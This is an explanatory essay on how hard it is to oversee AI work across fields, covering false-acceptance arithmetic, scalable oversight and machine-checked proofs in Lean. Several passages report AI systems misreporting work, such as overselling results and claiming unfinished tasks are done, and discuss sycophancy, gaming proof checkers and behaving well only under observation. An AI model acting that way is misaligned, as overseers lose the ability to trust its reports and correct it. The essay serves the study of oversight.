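# Which fields of work are hardest to supervise when AI knows more than its overseers?

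## What does it mean to supervise an AI that knows more than its overseer?

Supervising an AI system means judging its work well enough to correct it, train the system on that judgement, or refuse to act on the work. The overseer is the person or group who makes the judgement, along with any tools they use, which may include other AI systems. This was rarely hard in the early years of machine learning, when people labelled photographs of cats and could recognise a cat by looking. Language models now write proofs, programs, treatment plans and policy memoranda that many of their overseers could not have written. How well an overseer can judge such work depends on the field, because fields differ in how easy finished work is to check, how long a mistake takes to show, whether any fact settles who was right, and how much harm a mistake does.

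Google pays contractors, some through the Hitachi-owned outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, to rate answers from its Gemini models. Until a rule change reported in December 2024, a contractor with no scientific background could skip a niche cardiology question, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*. The old guideline, which Android Authority reproduced from a TechCrunch report, told raters without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to skip the task. The new one told them to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". A rater without that knowledge can still judge whether an answer is readable and on topic, but not whether a dose it gives is right. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* describes a rater who worked, under pressure to go faster, on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google replied that raters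 help it measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models, which matters because the harm from a bad rating depends on how the rating is used.

### What a verdict is for

An overseer's verdict can serve as a training signal, as a filter that stops bad work before anyone acts on it, or as a reason to undo an action already taken. Each use requires a verdict that beats chance, which means the overseer must accept a larger share of good work (t) than of wrong work (f, the false acceptance rate).

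For training, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives this condition mathematically. The setting is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes a batch of answers to a problem, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and the training step shifts the model towards the answers that scored better than the rest of the batch. Let p be the model's probability of giving a bad answer. When the checker makes mistakes, p changes over time at the rate

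−η × (t − f) / σ(p) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is a positive constant for the size of the training step and σ(p) is the spread of the rewards within the batch. Everything here except t − f is positive, so the sign of t − f alone decides the direction. If t exceeds f, bad answers die out. If the two are equal, the model drifts. If f exceeds t, training makes the model worse until it is always wrong.

In theory, therefore, a training signal that favors correct work even weakly should be enough, given time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training against real software test suites that let some faulty programs through but still separate right from wrong on average. As the theory predicts, errors did not multiply. But in two of the three experimental families they did not die out either, and they stayed level in a continuation to twice the length. Close to half of the reward that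 leaked through gaps in the tests went to code with real bugs.

When t equals f, a filter discards work at random, so the proportion of good work to bad stays the same. Correcting work after it has been used wastes more, because an overseer who cannot tell good from bad reverses sound decisions as readily as unsound ones, and every reversal takes resources. Some of the harm has also already happened by then, so correction helps little when that harm cannot be undone.

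### How much a verdict is worth

Suppose that a share b of the work reaching the overseer is good. Of all the work, the overseer rightly accepts a share bt and wrongly accepts a share (1 − b)f. The share of accepted work that is good is therefore

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 pieces of work, 800 are good (b = 0.8), and the overseer accepts 90% of the good ones (t = 0.9). If the overseer also accepts 10% of the wrong pieces (f = 0.1), the accepted work includes 720 good pieces and 20 wrong ones, so 97.3% of it is good. If the overseer instead accepts 80% of the wrong pieces (f = 0.8), the accepted work includes 720 good pieces and 160 wrong ones, so 81.8% of it is good. Without any review, 80% would be good. In the second case, reviewing all 1,000 pieces therefore raises the share of good work by less than two percentage points, and 80 good pieces are rejected.

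The ratio t/f determines how much review helps. Before review, good work outnumbers wrong work by 4 to 1, and acceptance multiplies those odds by t/f, which is 9 for the sharp overseer and 1.125 for the poor one. The ratio needed depends on the work. On problems at the edge of a system's ability, perhaps only a fifth of its answers are good, and then even the sharp overseer's accepted work is only 69% good. If mistakes are so serious that 99% of accepted work must be good, then with b at 0.8 and t at 0.9, the false acceptance rate has to be about 3.6% or lower.

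The overseer does not know f and cannot work it out from how often they accept work. The poor overseer accepts 88% of what arrives. So would a sharp overseer (f = 0.1) who received work that was 97.5% good, but 99.7% of what they accepted would be good. To tell these situations apart, somebody needs the right answers for at least a sample of the work. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about his research at OpenAI, Leike (2024) described the supervision of hard tasks as sorting work into two classes without access to the ground truth. He listed some substitutes for it: running the code to see what happens, paying a more expert person for better labels, or planting a flaw to see whether the overseer finds it. All have limits. At some point there are no better experts to pay, and planted flaws may not resemble natural ones.

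A kind of work is unsupervisable when the overseer's verdict, reached within budget and before harm is done, barely separates right from wrong, so that t/f in the formula is close to 1. This is a matter of degree, and it depends on the budget and the deadline as well as the overseer's knowledge. For example, a reviewer who needs a week to find the vulnerability in a code change but has only an hour is in practice no better than one who could never find it. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) argued that the more central case is an action that a human would understand after a long investigation, when there aren't enough resources to investigate every action that thoroughly. He thought discussions of oversight focus too much on actions that no human could ever understand. He also distinguished too little throughput, when the budget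 doesn't cover enough verdicts, from too much latency, when verdicts arrive too late.

More money does not always help, though. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists as a fundamental problem that people can judge hard examples poorly even with perfect information and extended time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, calls the worst cases "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Human approval does not indicate correctness on such tasks, and the paper concludes that direct training on human feedback is not sufficient. Shlegeris grants that some actions are too subtle to evaluate on any budget. The dispute is about how much important work is this hard to judge, and the answer probably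 differs between a code change and a housing policy.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that careful human oversight will be too expensive to apply to every action of a powerful system. It describes the growing practice of using a cheaper AI system instead, as a judge during training and a monitor in deployment. The cheaper system covers far more cases, but it is less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the system it oversees.

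### Judging the work and judging its source

An overseer who cannot follow a piece of work may still know something about where it came from. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. Someone checking the accuracy of a string theory textbook can try to follow the physics, or can look into the peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it. Most real judgements mix the two. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent it. A superintelligent Bob could invent it easily, so the same story would be much weaker evidence.

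Knowledge of the process helps an overseer estimate two terms in the formula: b, the share of good work to expect from this source, and f, the false acceptance rate. Carlsmith imagines an employer whose code review catches innocent mistakes but would miss bugs hidden on purpose. The false acceptance rate is low for an honest employee but high for a dishonest one, and the employer can't tell from the code which rate applies.

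People constantly rely on this sort of evidence about one another, because they usually have reason to think a colleague is trying to do the job well. They have less reason to think so of an AI system. Carlsmith suggests two ways to look for such reasons. Researchers can study how a system generalises. If an overseer can check physics problems of difficulty one and two but not three, training the system on level one and testing it on level two gives some indication of what will happen on level three. Researchers can also try to read a system's internal states to learn what it is trying to do. The generalisation test is unreliable if the system is deliberately behaving well under observation, so it is weakest when an overseer would most want to rely on it.

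### Optimisation pressure

When developers train a system on an overseer's approval, or generate many outputs and keep the one the overseer likes best, they remove the errors that the overseer notices and leave the rest. This effect, called optimisation pressure, raises the false acceptance rate, f, even if the system has no tendency to deceive.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that, of the 200 wrong pieces in the earlier thousand, 100 contain obvious errors and 100 contain subtle ones. The overseer accepts 5% of the obviously wrong pieces, 85% of the subtly wrong ones, and still 90% of good work. Training on approval then removes 90 of the obviously wrong pieces. The outcome depends on whether good work or subtly wrong work replaces them.

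| Situation | Good before review | False acceptance rate | Overseer accepts | Good among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 45% | 81% | 88.9% |
| 90 obvious errors become good work | 89% | 78% | 89% | 90.4% |
| 90 obvious errors become subtle errors | 80% | 81% | 88% | 81.6% |

If the obvious errors become good work, training has done what its designers wanted, but review now adds only 1.4 percentage points, down from 8.9, because the system has learned to avoid most of the errors the overseer could catch. If the obvious errors become subtle ones, the accepted work is worse than before training. The overseer can hardly distinguish these outcomes, because the approval rate rises by nearly the same amount in both. The equation in *Rate or Fate?* gives only the direction of learning at each moment and leaves out this change in errors, though the paper notes that t and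 f may drift during training.

Which outcome is more likely depends on whether it is easier for a system to be right or to look right. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so might cover the mess with something it cannot see through. With language models, Carlsmith expects sycophancy, meaning work that plays to the evaluator's biases, and outright cheating on tests, neither of which requires a hidden plan. Leike reported experimental evidence of a milder effect. When his team trained a model on grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct answers and not for persuading anyone, human judges became less accurate at telling its correct solutions from its incorrect ones. The judges had only 45 seconds per solution, so the result applies more to hurried review than to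 careful review, though a great deal of review is hurried.

### Scalable oversight, and whether direct review still works

Research on how to supervise in these conditions is called scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues focused mainly on limited resources: designers have some way to evaluate what they really want, such as asking a person, but it takes too many resources to use often. Their example is a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost something. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses instead on ability. It defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires, whether through labels, reward signals or critiques. It also proposes studying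 the problem through "sandwiching" experiments, in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, and experts step in only at the end to judge whether they succeeded. Scalable oversight methods include AI-written critiques and debate between AI systems. They aim to lower f for an overseer who could not have done the work, and their results so far vary with the task.

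Not everyone thought in 2025 that overseers needed such methods yet. Late that year, Evan Hubinger's essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, described the difficulty as a loss of ground truth. A human who can read a transcript and see what went wrong can fix the fault and try again. With a smarter system, the actions may be too complex to follow and the faults too subtle to catch. But he wrote that current models were "still safely in the regime" where people could understand what the models did by reviewing it directly. Overseers sometimes needed a model's help with transcripts, but only because there was so much to read.

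By mid-2026, the volume of code to review was no longer a minor problem. Fortune (2026) reported that code review had become the new constraint at Anthropic after Claude took over writing code, and that the company responded by using a team of Claude instances. In one example, a developer used Claude to rewrite a large piece of software in six days. Anthropic's Boris Cherny estimated that the job would have taken a human team about a year. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* added that an automated Claude reviewer now examines every proposed code change. Hubinger could reply that a human could still understand any one of those changes. On Shlegeris's account, a failure of oversight looks exactly like this in practice, with each change still understandable to a human. Hubinger's reply also depends on systems continuing to leave a readable record, and the UK AI Security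 Institute (AISI) found experts divided over whether future models will reason in internal states instead of in text.

In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Claude. It ran to about 17 million lines of code, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* described as too much for any human to digest. The proof does not refute Hubinger's claim, which was about catching misbehaviour in transcripts, but it does show that people cannot always judge what these systems produce by reading it. An independent organisation was still able to run the code through a mechanical proof checker, and declared full confidence in it the next day, but few other fields have a comparable tool.

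## What makes work in a field easy or hard to check?

A mechanical checker could test a formal proof of 17 million lines because fixed rules determine whether each step follows from earlier ones. No such rules exist for checking a treatment plan, but the patient's recovery may show within weeks whether the plan was good. Housing policy also lacks fixed rules for checking it, and its results take longer to appear.

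Four criteria help describe these differences. Verifiability is how reliably and easily someone can check a finished piece of work, whoever made it. Feedback delay is the time between acting on the work and learning whether it was right. Ground truth is a fact, independent of the overseer's opinion, that settles whether the work was right. Cost of error is the harm that follows when an overseer accepts wrong work, which is greater when nobody can undo it.

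### How the criteria come apart

A field can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Forecasts of the distant future have a ground truth, but as Carlsmith points out, nobody has access to it when they need to judge the forecast. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a moment, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population. A theorem in pure mathematics may never have a practical consequence that could expose an error, but a reader or a machine can check the proof as soon as it exists.

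Quick feedback can also be misleading. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) retells the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he gave them the disease. The feedback was prompt and clear, but it led him to believe wrongly that he had a gift for diagnosis. Proxy measures, which are quick to take but only stand in for the result that matters, carry a similar risk. A school can learn within days that its pupils' test scores have risen without knowing whether they understand the subject better.

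How much harm an error does is separate from how hard the work is to check. A bug that is a nuisance in a video game would be a disaster in a radiotherapy machine, although it may be equally hard to find in both.

### Answers that come late and answers that never come

Some work is hard to check when a decision has to be made but becomes easier to check later. Nobody may be able to evaluate a strategy memo today, but in six months some of its predictions will have come true or failed. Other work never gets a settled answer. Philosophers have argued about free will for centuries and are unlikely to settle it in another two years.

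Even when an answer arrives late, an organisation can use it to see which overseers were right and give those overseers' judgements more weight in future. Carlsmith also suggests that researchers keep recent events out of a model's training data, ask the model to forecast them, and see whether a given method of oversight leads to accurate forecasts.

But a late answer comes too late to change the decision, and by then the developer may have replaced the system that did the work. Late answers also tend to be few. Suppose an adviser is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, and a client wants to know whether the adviser is better than a coin toss. By a standard statistical calculation, the client needs about 150 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of mistaking luck for skill. At one resolved question a month, that takes more than twelve years.

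In fields where the right answer never becomes known, people usually rely on agreement among experts. Carlsmith notes that analytic philosophers agree fairly well about which arguments are good and which objections are forceful, even though they disagree about the big questions. But agreement is weaker evidence than ground truth. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives an example of unreliable expert judgement: nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. They gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists could correct this mistake because experiments could test it, whereas a shared mistake can last indefinitely in a field without ground truth.

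### Earlier ways of sorting tasks

Wei wanted to know which tasks AI will learn to do. His answer, which he calls "verifier's law", is that the more easily people can verify the results of a task, the more easily they can train AI to do it. He lists five properties:

- objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are
- fast to verify: a check takes a few seconds
- scalable to verify: one can check many solutions at the same time
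- low noise: the result of the check follows the quality of the solution closely
- continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem

Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons is a problem with all five properties. Anyone can measure a proposed arrangement, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. Google's AlphaEvolve system works on problems like this by guessing and checking on a large scale.

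As evidence, Wei observes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones from the past ten years had every property except continuous reward. He adds that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because it means researchers have done rather little to measure how AI systems perform on tasks that are hard to score.

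He also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to check a solution to a competition math problem, and good test cases show whether a program works without anyone having to read it line by line. But an answer key exists only for problems that somebody has already solved, so tests are more useful for new work.

If verifier's law holds, AI systems will be strongest where people can most easily check them. But Carlsmith thinks developers could train systems on tasks with precise metrics until the systems gain general abilities that carry over to work nobody can evaluate well. Reliability may not carry over to the same extent. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when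 they have not, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. The essay is based on its author's experience, not a controlled measurement.

Carlsmith sorts research fields by how people evaluate the work. In "number go up" fields, evaluators mainly check whether a precise metric has improved, such as a language model's error in predicting internet text. In normal science, which for him includes mathematics, they ask whether an experiment was interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data, or whether a calculation is correct. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, they can do little except think and argue.

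Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating normal science and a weak record of evaluating conceptual research. He attributes the difference to empirical feedback, which scientists get by testing their ideas against new data, and to formal methods, the techniques for checking mathematics and logic. Fields with less of either seem harder to judge. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, some debates in theoretical physics produce no testable predictions, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments. Carlsmith classifies research by how people can test it, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but he does not class it as conceptual research because scientists could evaluate it through its predictions and mathematics.

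*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* takes the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from Leike. The distinction applies to single tasks, so one project can contain both kinds. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, but it can still be easy to supervise. Few people could write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but almost anyone can tell whether it shows one. Deciding what a research paper implies is also fuzzy, and it is much closer to the hard-to-supervise tasks described earlier.

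| Scheme | Verifiability | Feedback delay | Ground truth | Cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei's five properties | Fast, scalable, low-noise checks | Checks must take seconds | General agreement on what is good | Left out |
| Carlsmith's three sorts of field | A metric, formal methods, or only argument | Feedback must come before the verdict | May exist but be out of reach | Discussed separately |
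| Crisp and fuzzy tasks | Clear or unclear criteria | Not part of the definition | Expert agreement | Not part of the definition |

Wei can leave out the harm an error causes because a wrong answer during training usually causes very little. An overseer deciding whether to act on an answer needs to consider that harm.

### What research on human experts adds

Psychologists disagreed about whether experts deserve trust. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) traced the disagreement to which experts each side studied. Decision researchers had looked mainly at people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found poor judgement, while cognitive psychologists had concentrated on experts in static subjects such as physics and found skill.

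In the evidence Shanteau reviewed, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, mathematicians, accountants and insurance analysts performed well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed badly despite their professional experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule.

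Kahneman had spent much of his career studying flawed intuitions and Klein skilled ones, yet they were surprised by how much they agreed. They concluded that sound intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues, and long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test turns positive because infants show early signs and the nurses have seen many infants. A stock trader has no such signs to learn, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-term political forecasting has a similar problem. Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

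Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task itself is predictable. Weather forecasting meets this condition better than most professions. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate, and that differences between tasks were much greater than differences between forecasters. This gives some support to comparing fields of work, since the task may matter more than the person doing it.

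People who oversee AI can become good at judging its work only if they find out which of their verdicts were wrong. They usually learn little about the work they rejected, because nobody acts on it. Their confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are right. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence often reflects how consistent the information is rather than how good it is, so a fluent and coherent AI-written argument can leave an overseer sure of a wrong conclusion.

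A regular environment, where the same cues keep predicting the same faults, is harder to find when the work comes from AI. A reviewer may have learned over years that people who cite carelessly also reason carelessly. But training a system on human approval can improve its citations without improving its reasoning, and then the reviewer can no longer judge the reasoning by the citations. The next model may make different mistakes, so experience with the previous one can mislead.

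The findings about intuition don't limit what overseers can do with time and tools, such as run a test, look up a source or spend a week on a calculation. An AI system may also succeed at a task where people fail. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgements with mechanical ones, such as predictions from a statistical formula. The mechanical judgements were better in 63 studies and worse in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. Formulas can pick up weak regularities that people miss, and they apply them consistently. An overseer may therefore have to supervise a system that is skilled at a task where human intuition is useless, and can recognise that skill only by recording how well the system does over many cases. Staying alert while doing this is also difficult, because people tend to become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm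 is in charge, which is known as automation bias.

### Is checking easier than doing?

The hope of supervising a more capable system rests largely on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. A Sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Wei notes that a team of engineers needs years to build a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly check whether it works. Kahneman and Klein mention a puzzle that asks which word goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people quickly find "sky", but everyone recognises it as the answer. Similarly, strong chess players can see that a grandmaster's move is right once someone leads them through it.

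Some work is no easier to check than to do. By Wei's account, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it. Even an easy check helps only if someone does it. Kahneman and Klein describe a question that asks for the price of a ball when a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half of students at the most selective American universities get it wrong, and about 90% at somewhat less selective ones, though the check takes seconds.

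John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking a solution seems easier than producing one because of the problems people think of. Many think of the conjecture in computer science that P does not equal NP. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, and the conjecture implies that some of these problems are hard to solve. It therefore shows at most that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check. As a counterexample, Wentworth offers programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts.

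Critics replied that a customer does not have to accept every program. If the customer cannot tell whether a program halts, they can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. The programmer can also supply a proof that it halts. One commenter gave a simpler example. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who sees only the product would have to factor it, which is very hard, to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Checking becomes easy if they are also given the two primes. An overseer can likewise ask an AI system for work in a form that is easy to check, at least in fields where such a form exists.

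Sending work back is less useful when flawed work looks fine. A commenter defending Wentworth's position argued that checking becomes hard when there is an adversary, because the checker must handle whatever the adversary chose to fool them. Writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure. On this view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. The argument applies even if an AI system intends no deception, since training on approval also favours errors that reviewers miss.

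The main reply was that AI systems could help overseers by looking for flaws, which people could then confirm. Finding a security flaw in a large program is very hard, but confirming one that someone else has found is usually easy. The critic who made this reply had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Another commenter objected that fixing reported flaws never shows that none are left. To conclude that none are left, the overseer has to trust the AI system when it reports no more problems.

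Wentworth's defender also doubted that the lack of known counterexamples meant much, because people would mostly fail to notice a flaw that is hard to recognise even after someone has pointed it out. The critic proposed measuring, in fields with a ground truth, whether people need one hour, ten or a hundred to confirm a real flaw. In software, a person who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by breaking into the system, even if nobody else follows the reasoning. This answer is convincing for software, but it depends on having a system to break into. When an adviser claims that a foreign policy rests on a false assumption, others may disagree, and no demonstration will settle the matter in time. The premise that checking is easier than doing is therefore safest in fields where people can quickly establish the ground truth.

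### How sure an overseer needs to be

The critic also argued that a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough for delegating tasks to AI. Whether that is so depends on what the missed errors cost. Suppose that right work brings a benefit B, wrong work causes a loss L, and turning work away brings neither. If the probability that the work is right is p, accepting it brings pB − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when

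p > L / (B + L)

If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the overseer should be more than 50% sure the work is right before accepting it. If the harm is 20 times as large as the good, the threshold is 95.2%, and if it is 99 times as large, the threshold is 99%.

The same reviewer can therefore be good enough for one task and useless for another. Take the two hypothetical overseers from the earlier batch of work, 80% of which was good. Both accept 90% of good work, but the sharp overseer accepts 10% of wrong work and the poor one 80%. The best policy depends on how L compares with B:

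| Overseer | Best to accept everything | Best to follow the overseer's verdict | Best to refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | L below 0.44B | L from 0.44B to 36B | L above 36B |
| Poor | L below 2B | L from 2B to 4.5B | L above 4.5B |

When mistakes do little harm, review does more harm by rejecting good work than it prevents by stopping wrong work. If mistakes are very harmful, even work that passes review is too risky to use, so the verdict is worth following only between these limits. That range is narrow for the poor overseer, and as a verdict approaches chance it shrinks to nothing, in this case at L = 4B. Counting the resources used for review, which the table leaves out, would narrow the range further.

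Refusing work can also do harm, since a patient whose doctor rejects every treatment plan may get worse. If refusal does harm C, the threshold falls to (L − C)/(B + L). With L at 20B and C at 5B, the overseer needs to be 71.4% sure instead of 95.2%. But the calculation averages over many decisions, so an organisation that could not survive a single large loss should set a higher threshold.

### Grading a field

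These quantities are rarely known precisely, so a rough scale of strong, partial and weak is less misleading than a number. Strong always means favourable to the overseer, so a field whose mistakes do little harm and can be reversed is strong on cost of error.

| Criterion | Strong | Partial | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | An affordable check catches nearly all errors that matter | Affordable checks catch many errors but miss important kinds | No affordable check does much better than chance |
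| Feedback delay | Results arrive within weeks | Results take months or a few years | Results take many years or never arrive |
| Ground truth | Facts settle most questions | Facts settle some questions, or people can see them only through proxies | Experts can only compare opinions |
| Cost of error | Harm is small and reversible | Harm is serious but limited, or expensive to reverse | Harm is severe and irreversible |

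A single grade can hide large differences within a field. In auditing, for example, checking receivables and looking for fraud would earn different grades for verifiability. The four grades also can't be added up into a score, because a weak grade on cost of error raises the standard that checking has to meet. A check that is adequate for a draft budget may be far from adequate for a decision to go to war.

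## Can mathematicians vouch for proofs they cannot follow?

Long before AI systems wrote proofs, mathematicians accepted some that nobody had followed in full. In 2019 Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, said he believed that no human knew all the details of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*, he thought the community accepted it because senior mathematicians had declared it sound. A new proof may cite 20 papers, one of which contains 1,000 pages of dense reasoning. If someone they respect relies on that paper, few readers will check it themselves, and the others will trust that person's judgment instead.

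Refereeing catches some mistakes. After Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer found a serious flaw that took Wiles another year to repair, according to Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*. But referees cannot fully check some proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on it and would say only that they were 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then set out to have a computer check the proof, which took about 20 work-years according to his *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

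Referees also used to rely on bad writing as a sign of bad mathematics, which they can't do with AI-written proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also write mathematics terribly and emphasise the wrong things. An AI system writes convincingly whether its proof is right or wrong.

### How a machine checks a proof

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof against the basic rules of logic. The one most popular with mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013. Lean comes with a shared library called Mathlib, which by Hales's count holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors.

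The work starts with a formal statement, the theorem written in Lean using definitions from the library. Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of it is any expression that has that type. To check a proof, Lean therefore only has to work out its type and compare that type with the statement.

People and AI systems write Lean proofs in a shorthand. A large program called the elaborator expands the shorthand into a minimal language, and a small program called the kernel then checks the expanded proof step by step. If the elaborator makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result, so mathematicians mainly need to trust the kernel.

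Every proof starts from axioms, which are assumptions that nobody proves. Lean's three standard axioms are roughly that equivalent statements count as equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and that one can treat equivalent objects as the same object. Lean can print the axioms behind any theorem, and a careful reader checks that list. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows why. The firm had found a text-handling function that gave an empty string under Lean's logical definition but the whole string when compiled. That contradiction was enough to "prove" anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. But the proof worked only by trusting the compiler, and that assumption appeared on the list as a fourth axiom.

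The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI help, and it passed Lean's kernel. The developers fixed the bug an hour after receiving a report, according to their own account, which skybrian quoted on the forum Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

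Programmers have written other kernels in different languages to guard against such bugs, since two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. This works better against accidents than against deliberate cheating. The kernel nanoda did not have the July bug, but release notes from Lean (2026) warn that a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Lean also reported a separate case in which both kernels had accepted the same bogus proof. De Moura's slides, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, warn that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning will exploit every shortcut. One answer is to prove that the checker itself is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) did so for parts of a kernel and found a real bug. Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent.

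### What people still have to confirm

When a proof checker accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Buzzard gives an example in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Suppose someone states Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". Lean accepts this as well-formed. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

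That slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous. If someone wrote the theorem for values of n that are both at least 3 and less than 3, it would cover no values at all, so a trivial proof would pass.

A Lean expert can usually check a two-line statement at a glance, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. When Buzzard wrote his post, a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, all in a library written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked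 the definitions of the most exotic groups carefully. He thought the best evidence for those definitions was that the proof had succeeded, presumably because a wrong list of groups would probably have made the theorem false. That is reasonable evidence, but it is much weaker than the kernel's check of the proof.

Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any claim that Lean has checked a proof:

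- Does the formal statement match the intended theorem?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove that exact statement?
- Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean?

Computers can do nearly all the work on the last three. The first needs someone who understands the mathematics, though not necessarily the proof.

### A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that nobody yet understands

The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Its formal statement is unusually easy to check. For every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0, if s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. This statement was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before Levent Alpöge announced the proof he had found with Claude, so neither he nor Claude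 could have tailored the statement to the proof.

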